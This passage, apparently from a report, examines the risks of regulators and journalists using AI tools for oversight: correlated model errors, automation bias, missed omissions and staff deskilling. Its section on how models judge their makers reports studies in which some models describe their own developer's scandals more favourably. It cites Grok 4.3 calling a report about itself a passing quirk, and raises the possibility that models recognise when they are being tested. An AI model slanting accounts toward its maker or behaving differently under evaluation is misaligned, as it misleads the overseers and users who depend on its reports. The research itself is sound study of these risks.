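The choice of baseline matters in other studies too. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. But random choice is a strange baseline for hiring, since sensible employers would all turn down somebody who could not do the job. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with several measures of similarity and reached a milder conclusion. The models were alike, but they seldom all decided against the same person, and rewording the instructions alone produced some variety.

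The dispute over why errors coincide matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger. Knight and Leveson remarked that in operation it does not matter why programs fail on the same input. If a company and its regulator both miss a case, nobody deals with it, whatever the reason. But if the case is hard only for models, the regulator's AI tool has weakened oversight by replacing a check that worked. If the case is hard for everybody, the regulator's staff would probably have missed it without the tool too.

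To tell these situations apart, researchers need to compare models with people on the same material. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares models' and human readers' judgments of what is important in a text. Different models largely agreed with each other and only weakly with the readers. This suggests that an examiner who reads AI summaries instead of the full text may miss things that people would have noticed, and that another company's model might well leave out the same things.

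### When a better shared tool makes decisions worse

A shared tool can do harm even if it has no blind spot. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of applicants, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it made its own ranking, it would often get its first choice. When two equally good rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either ranking is better, on average, than the second choice on that ranking, so an independent ranking has some value.

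Their theorem also requires that the firm hiring second does better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately. When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use regardless of what the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

An agency and a newspaper that each have the staff for only one investigation are in a similar position. If both use the same tool to rank suspicious companies, whichever starts second will probably investigate the company ranked second, and neither will judge for itself which company looks worst. The comparison is loose, because overseers can investigate the same company. The theorem also shows only that such an algorithm exists, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off.

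Later work is less critical of monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much a hiring market can lose from monoculture and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the usual objections, such as the fear that the same people will be shut out everywhere, either fail or are not decisive. Both conclusions may be right about hiring without applying to oversight, because a firm that settles for its second choice still gets an employee, while a harm that two overseers both miss continues.

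### One model on both sides of an inspection

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for medical advice and has to share its incident reports with a regulator. It receives 10,000 reports in a year, of which 100 describe serious harm. The company and the regulator both use the same model to choose which reports staff should read, and the model misses ten of the 100.

If the regulator had used an equally good but independent method, the two together would have missed only about one report. With the same model and instructions, they miss the same ten, and they can't detect the gap by comparing their lists. Two independent lists of 90 reports would share about 81, and a statistician could estimate from this overlap that about 100 serious reports exist (90 × 90 / 81). The same calculation for two identical lists gives only 90. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* gives the same warning about teams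 of AI agents, whose shared failures can look exactly like genuine agreement.

Missing ten reports out of 100 is dangerous if those ten have something in common that the others lack. They might be the only reports about patients who gradually stopped seeing a doctor, none of which describes an injury on its own. If all 100 reports describe the same fault, missing ten may not matter much, because the other 90 will reveal it.

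*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how several models can come to make the same errors. If a rare type of case is absent from the data on which the models were trained, all of them may get it wrong, and retraining them on the same data will not help. If the error instead comes from chance in training, retraining can produce a model that gets the case right. The paper's proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show how common it is in chatbots.

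The two sides would also have to use the model in similar ways. A company may ask which reports could lead to a lawsuit, while the regulator asks which ones suggest harm. Gorecki and Hardt's results imply that these different instructions would make the two lists differ somewhat. The overlap is harder to predict if the two sides use different products built on one foundation model. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that systems with the same training data produced more uniform outcomes, but their results for shared foundation models were less clear.

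Finally, the harm would have to stay hidden from everyone else, and the regulator's staff would need to have had a real chance of finding it without the model. Suppose that before buying the tool, the regulator could read only 500 reports a year, chosen at random. It would have found about five of the 100 serious ones, far fewer than with the tool, but it would have had about a 40% chance of reading at least one of the ten that the model always misses. If the regulator stops reading random reports because the tool works so well, that chance falls to zero.

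None of the published correlations gives the value of r for this case. Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly. A screening tool can miss a serious complaint only by leaving it unflagged, so two tools that are both wrong about one always agree. The relevant figure is how often both tools are wrong together, measured on complaints rather than exam questions. Measuring it would require running both tools on complaints that people had already read and classified.

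### How models judge their own makers

The errors discussed so far are accidental and favour nobody in particular. A more specific worry arises when a reporter uses ChatGPT to investigate OpenAI, or a regulator uses Claude to examine Anthropic, because the model may be biased towards the company that made it.

Some AI models discuss their own company's scandals more favourably than other companies' scandals. To test for this, Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models from those companies discuss them, using 25 different prompts. Other models then scored how favourable each response was. Finke and Casper adjusted for how bad each story was and how gentle each model was in general, and they had registered the method in advance.

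On their scale, a score of 1 would mean that a model always defends its maker and always condemns the others, and 0 would mean equal treatment. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no evidence of favouritism. One of the most extreme responses came from xAI's Grok 4.3, which was given a blog post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 called this a "transient reasoning quirk" and advised the user to change nothing.

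The average effects are small, and a user would not notice them in a single conversation. For a reporter checking one story, the model's ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger problem. But a small bias in one direction adds up if an agency uses a model to summarize thousands of complaints about the company that made the model.

*Value Leakage* (2026) describes a different test, in which models estimated the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. Three Claude models gave a lower estimate when the question mentioned an investment in Anthropic than when it named another AI company. Two GPT models showed no such difference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the question named Google. The results of the two studies therefore match for Anthropic and Google but not for OpenAI, which may only mean that favouritism depends on the task.

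Nobody knows where the favouritism comes from. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train it in deliberately or by accident, for example by training on its employees' writing, or that a model might develop it by itself. They point out that Anthropic, in its published principles, asks Claude to be even-handed on political topics but also to be cautious about actions that could harm the company's reputation. For all four companies whose models showed the effect, the newest model tested showed it least. Newer models may really be fairer, or they may be better at recognizing a test.

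An overseer can largely avoid this bias by using a model from a company it is not investigating. Leniency by all models towards the whole AI industry would be harder to avoid, and Finke and Casper's method could not have detected it. They compared each model's treatment of its own developer with its treatment of rival companies, so any leniency towards all seven companies would have cancelled out. To detect it, researchers would have to compare the models' responses with those of human readers, or add scandals from other industries.

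## Whether people catch the mistakes of the tools they use

Public bodies usually respond to worries about AI by saying that a person checks its output. The FDA says this about its AI tool Elsa, and many newsroom policies require such a check. Experiments only partly support relying on these checks. Professionals who get wrong advice from a machine often follow it, even after training. They seem to do better when they have their own information about the case, enough time, and someone to answer to. Omissions take the most work to check for, and they are likely to cause people to miss slow changes.

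### Bias, anchoring and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own knowledge or other evidence should prompt doubt. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. A pilot may follow a wrong instruction, or fail to act because no alarm sounded. Similarly, an examiner may miss a problem in a file because the screening tool did not flag it.

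Selective adherence means following advice only when it fits what one already believes. The machine's agreement can then make a prejudice look like a finding, even though the person isn't deferring to the machine.

Anchoring is the influence of a starting value on later judgement, even when that value carries no information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman and gives the usual explanation, that people start from the number they see and adjust too little. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, cites an experiment in which rigged dice changed the sentences people chose for identical facts. An AI first draft could have a similar effect. An official who disagrees with the draft and rewrites it might still end up closer to it than if they had started from a blank page.

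It is still reasonable to trust a tool that is usually right. Trust becomes bias when the user accepts an output despite good evidence against it. People also overrule tools on a hunch, which usually makes things worse if the tool is right more often than they are. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

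### Officials and judges

The best-known experiments on public officials found less automation bias than one might expect. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants who believed an algorithm had made the prediction followed it no more than those who believed a human expert had. In a second study, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's supposed source. A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made officials more wary.

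These studies measured whether people defer to algorithms *more than to human experts*. Participants could have followed bad advice quite often and still shown no automation bias in this sense. An examiner's acceptance of a faulty AI summary is a problem for oversight even if the examiner would have accepted the same summary from a colleague.

Dutch police officers showed selective adherence more clearly. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the ones that matched their own intuition, and explaining the system's reasoning did not affect their trust. Such officers may well correct a faulty recommendation, but they will not let a sound one change their minds when their intuition is wrong. Likewise, a regulator who already thinks well of a company might accept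 a favorable summary of it without checking.

In several parts of the United States, judges see a score that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews evidence that judges often override recommendations to release people, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Yet in simulated cases, seeing a score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge can therefore reject a score's recommendation and still, without noticing, give risk more weight because of the score.

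Field evidence on judges is thin. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. They argue that a judge may follow scores more readily after seeing them more often, and less readily after seeing them fail. If so, a trial that shows scores in half of the cases could understate their influence once every case has one. This argument rests on a mathematical model rather than observation, but its second assumption implies that errors reduce a judge's trust only if the judge finds out about them.

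### Doctors who received wrong advice

The most informative trials with language models come from medicine, where researchers can plant an error and compare the result with a known diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

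In the trial, physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The accuracy of their top diagnosis was 18 points lower with flawed advice. Both figures average over six cases, and the flawed advice contained errors in only three, so the drop on those three was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made their decisions worse than they were with no advice.

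*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with 27 radiologists that found much bigger effects. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
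|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers caught more of the AI's mistakes, so an agency whose staff lost their skills over the years would presumably catch fewer. But even the very experienced readers were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a bad suggestion. The figures do not apply directly to regulators, because the AI product was fictitious, its error rate was high, and reading a mammogram takes a kind of expert perception that reading a company's filing does not.

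### When suggestions change the checker's mind

A reviewer checks an AI draft against their own view, so the check is weaker if the draft has already changed that view. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. It changed both what those people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

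*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, covers two experiments with 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026) describes the first in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. People wrote about standardized testing while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of it. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

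The second experiment used GPT-4 and topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Participants gave their opinions weeks beforehand, and those opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Warning participants about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference, and most said the suggestions were balanced and had not influenced them.

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The AI assistant's suggestions arrived before the writers had worked out their own ideas, so they spent their effort deciding whether to agree with the suggestions. If the assistant raised a topic, that topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay, even not counting any suggested text the writer had accepted. The writers felt in full control because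 they could always edit the result.

In practice, people may not edit AI text much. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which writers were asked to edit AI-generated paragraphs on British political issues until the text reflected their own opinions. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. Some of the unchanged paragraphs may already have been accurate, since the AI generated them from the writer's own rating, notes or paragraph.

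The participants in the opinion experiments were not officials, the researchers had biased the assistants on purpose, and nobody knows whether the shift in opinion lasts. A judge who has read the evidence in a case will probably be harder to sway than someone asked for a quick opinion on fracking. The risk is greater on questions where the official has no view yet, such as which of a company's problems deserve attention.

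### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some call for officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand the tool, can overrule it and consider other information. Green argues that people cannot reliably do any of this. He argues that requiring it therefore does harm, because it makes even flawed tools seem safe to use and shifts blame from the leaders who bought the tool to the employee who failed to correct it.

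Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing. The court worried that the score might be inaccurate or biased, so it required a written warning and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless unless it changes some sentences, so it needs to be good enough to be used that way. The court's trust in judges allowed it to avoid asking whether COMPAS was good enough to change sentences.

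Austria's public employment service praises its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when critics point to its limits.

Before agencies adopt a tool, Green wants them to produce evidence that the proposed human review works. This is a fair demand even if the rest of the argument is too pessimistic. Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which reviewers have no way to look up. They can, however, compare a tool's summary with the original file, so review of documents could work considerably better than review of risk scores if reviewers do make that comparison.

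### What helps reviewers

Knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough to catch them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Training has a mixed record. The Pakistani physicians still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it does not show how much worse they would have done without it. The West Point cadets made fewer such errors than the public, possibly because of their training or because of the kind of person who gets into West Point.

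A tool's design can make its mistakes easier or harder to catch. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This makes sense, because a source lets the reader check the answer against something else, while an explanation is only more text from the same model.

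Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Those who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice scored 7.6 points higher. The rating was an average from three models of different families. Models tend to share mistakes, however, so an error common to all three could get a green light, giving the reviewer more reason to trust it.

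The best evidence for human review comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that its staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval, probably because they also had the caller's allegations to go on. The same paper cites earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance, while having to justify decisions to others reduces it. Judges should benefit from this because they publish their reasons, but an examiner who ticks a box on an internal form may not.

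### Two hundred summaries a day

Suppose an examiner has to check 200 AI summaries in an eight-hour day, 2% of them contain a serious error, and the examiner catches half of those. The number that get through is:

summaries × error rate × (1 − share caught) = 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2

Two missed errors a day add up to about 500 in a working year. With a 50% chance of catching each error, a reviewer would catch all four of a day's errors on only about one day in sixteen (0.5⁴).

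The examiner has 2.4 minutes for each summary, and the share caught must depend partly on that. Nobody has measured the relationship for regulators, so the shares in this table are assumptions:

| Summaries a day | Minutes for each | Serious errors | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 2 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 8 | 25% | 6 |

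On these assumptions, doubling the load from 200 to 400 triples the number of errors that get through. If the examiner still caught half of the errors, that number would only double.

A more accurate tool may help less than its error rate suggests, because examiners may stop checking once errors become rare. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% on 200 cases a day and the examiner stops checking, two errors a day still get through. Even at 2%, an examiner who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time and may never learn of the errors.

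### Omissions and slow change

A reviewer can catch an invented citation in an AI summary by looking it up, but can find an omission only by reading the original, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify independently. This suggests that reviewers will check for omissions less than for invented citations.

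Omissions are also common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI "scribes", which turn medical consultations into written notes. In those audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. A companion audit, *One note in three* (2026), found fewer, but points out that reading for what is missing is a different process from checking what is there. The share of omissions an audit reports depends partly on whether anyone looked for them.

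Using a second AI model as the checker does not solve this. Fox and colleagues gave AI checkers pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how often the flawed note got the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The checkers' rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions didn't make detection good enough to use. Having the model list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions.

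In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, however, physicians who reviewed notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other errors. People may therefore not share the models' weakness at catching omissions if they know what the note should contain. A doctor expects a note to mention allergies, but a regulator reading about a new kind of AI product has no list of what should be there. A list drawn up in advance would leave out any harm that nobody had thought of.

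Slow change is especially easy to miss in this way. Suppose a company reports every quarter what share of its AI system's decisions a person has reviewed, and the share starts at 40% and drops by two points each time. A summary of one quarter's report might reasonably leave this out, since two points is a small change and the report has more striking news. An examiner who compared the summary with the report might well agree. After three years the share would be down to 16%, and every summary could have passed an honest check. Somebody would have to compare the reports with one another to see the decline.

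## Loss of expertise inside oversight bodies

An examiner who has followed a company for years may notice that people now review far fewer of its AI system's decisions than they used to, while a newcomer who reads only the latest summary has nothing to compare it with. Oversight bodies can lose this knowledge when experienced staff get out of practice, when new staff never learn the work, or when experienced staff leave. Studies of other professions give mixed evidence that AI makes experienced people worse at their work, and somewhat better evidence that beginners learn less when they let AI do the work for them. Departures can remove expertise fastest, but recent departures at US regulators seem to have had causes other than AI.

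### How to tell the losses apart

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task, so it can happen only to people who once had the ability. A new employee who has always used the tool may be just as helpless without it, but a refresher course won't restore a skill that person never learned. An office can also lose an ability when experts leave, even if the remaining staff are as good at their own jobs as before.

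| What happens | What would reveal it | How long recovery might take |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff get out of practice | The same people do the same work without the tool, before and after a period of using it | Days or weeks if they have only stopped concentrating, longer if they have forgotten the method |
| New staff never learn the work | Newcomers who trained with the tool and newcomers who trained without it take the same unaided test | Months or years, with someone available to teach them |
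| Experts leave | Staff records show who left, what they worked on and who replaced them | Weeks if they agree to come back, years if the body has to train successors |

The recovery times are rough estimates. An agency's ordinary performance figures measure people and tools together, so they would not reveal the first two losses. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. The first group's results with AI had overstated their own ability. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so AI may not have caused the gap.

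*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) finds the same problem on a larger scale. AI companies have data on millions of conversations, but these mostly show people using skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether people are learning new skills, but the largest have only about a thousand participants.

### Doctors who worked without their AI tool

Colonoscopy allows an unusually direct test of deskilling, because researchers can count what doctors find. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible polyps on the screen. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived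 with those done without AI in the three months after.

Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognize an adenoma. It is more likely that they had stopped searching as hard. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it.

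The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the system, and AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those done with AI, against 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination lasted. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. That difference could be due to chance, but a change in workload or patients would explain it at least as well as deskilling would.

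In a reply published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" as another reading. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues answered that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

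A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
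|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden some deskilling. A few of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

The two studies, which share an author, Yuichi Mori, may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the tool. If so, an agency that lost its chatbot for an afternoon might do worse work than it did before it had one, but a longer interruption would give its staff time to recover their skills.

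Months of AI use cannot show what happens over ten years, though. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered a single group, with no comparison group, but accountancy is much closer to a bank examiner's work than colonoscopy is. An examiner who has forgotten how to reconstruct a set of accounts has to relearn the procedure, whereas spotting a polyp depends largely on attention, which can return quickly.

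### Beginners who learned with AI

New staff learn much of an oversight job by doing its routine parts, which are also the parts that AI does best. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

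The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors, a median of three against one, and had to work out what was wrong. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took two and a half minutes longer. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. The trial came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so a commercial bias would presumably have favoured the opposite result.

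Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed the results of 55 computer science students, some of whom had ChatGPT while the others had only web search. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on three programming tasks and the others 69%. But when the students then answered questions about the tasks from memory, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. The gap remained after 48 hours, when the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had apparently learned less to begin with.

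AI can help people learn too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test that day and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used AI worked with it, typically by asking for explanations. The 9% who had it do the work handed in better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they had to write without it.

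A tool's design can have a similar effect. Fan describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable negative effect on exam scores. Fan concludes that no existing study justifies a claim about the population as a whole, in either direction. Studies more consistently find that people learn little from work they hand over entirely, but no trial has yet randomly assigned people to do the thinking themselves or leave it to the AI.

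These results may understate the problem for lawyers. A programmer learns of a mistake when the program crashes, but a junior lawyer who misreads a precedent finds out only if a senior colleague reads the memo closely. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The senior lawyers could presumably tell which suggestions were good and learn from those.

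The evidence closest to investigative work concerns checking claims. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study in which people judged claims better while they had AI help, but their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it declined over several weeks. Investigators also have to persist when a line of inquiry stalls. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with an assistant that would give the answer on request. When the assistant was no longer available, its users did worse than the others and gave up more readily. Solving fraction problems is very different from investigating fraud, and people paid to finish an investigation have more reason to persist. Nobody has run a comparable trial on reviewing drug applications, where scientists have years of training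 before they start using the agency's chatbot.

Law clerks are especially at risk of not developing expertise, because they do much of a judge's research and many stay for only a year or two. If chambers give that research to an AI tool, a whole cohort of clerks could miss the practice before anyone noticed. The judges might still read case law very well, having learned to do so decades earlier, so the effect on the bench would appear only when those clerks became judges.

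### Experts who leave

US regulators lost many staff in 2025, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. In March, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 full-time jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would help centralize administrative work and would spare reviewers and inspectors. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Congress in May that its staff had fallen from about 5,000 to about 4,200 within a year. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to lay off roughly 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, but a federal judge halted the layoffs within days. Officials said these reductions were mainly meant to save money or narrow the agencies' missions.

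The Department of Transportation lost staff, including more than 100 attorneys, in the year before it promoted Gemini for drafting safety rules, according to ProPublica. One employee came away from a demonstration of Gemini thinking that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". At a separate event, Justin Ubert, a technology official at the department's transit agency, predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". The losses were part of wider cuts to the federal workforce, and ProPublica does not report that anyone lost a job because Gemini could do it, but the tool makes it easier for the department to leave the posts empty.

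An agency may also use AI in place of staff it would otherwise have hired. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which already regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms, is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) argues that staff alone cannot cover the increase and that the regulator will need software to read filings and rank risks. About two dozen professional bodies currently supervise these businesses. Their supervisors know how a dishonest solicitor or accountant tends to operate, and if few of them move to the Authority, much of that knowledge will be lost even though the Authority's own staff has not shrunk.

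Headcount is a poor measure of an oversight body's expertise. An agency that loses 50 payroll staff can still judge the industry independently, but if the only engineer who understands a certain type of pipeline valve retires, the agency could lose that ability for that valve. Specialist reporting is similarly fragile. Ars Technica dismissed its senior AI reporter, and a smaller outlet that did the same might have had nobody else who knew the subject.

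Junior posts matter for the future supply of experts. Fan cites early studies that found declines in junior hiring at companies that adopted AI, and economic models in which automating entry-level tasks removes the way beginners learn unwritten skills. If newsrooms and agencies follow the same pattern, they will have fewer experienced people to promote in ten years, even if today's experts stay in practice.

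### Doing the work and judging the tool

A safety reviewer needs expertise both to assess a drug trial unaided and to notice when an AI summary of the trial is wrong. An agency that loses this expertise therefore needs the tool more and is less able to check it. Shen and Tamkin raise the same concern about software, because the programmers who used AI did worst on the fault-finding questions, and companies need people who supervise AI-written code to find faults. In the mammogram experiment, too, the least experienced radiologists caught the fewest errors.

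Judging work can take less skill than doing it. An editor may spot a weak argument in an article they could not have written. An agency could also test an AI tool on old files for which it already knows the right answers. But someone had to work out those answers, and new products will raise questions that the old files do not cover. An agency without its own experts would have to borrow some or use a second AI model to check the first, and the two models may well make the same mistakes.

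Ordinary turnover could bring an agency to this point without anyone forgetting anything. Suppose an office has 100 reviewers who can all work unaided, ten percent of the staff leave each year, and every replacement learns the job only with the tool. The number who can still work unaided after *n* years is:

100 × 0.9ⁿ

About 48 of the original reviewers remain after seven years, and about 35 after ten. If cuts remove 25 of the original reviewers at the start and the office later refills their posts, fewer than half of the original group remain after four more years.

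An oversight office that adopts an AI tool may at first only rely on it, while its staff can still meet deadlines without it. The office becomes dependent when too few of them can work unaided to meet those deadlines. It may not notice the change, because its output stays the same. Only the few reviewers who could still tell good work from bad would be able to warn it, and they would also be the closest to retirement.

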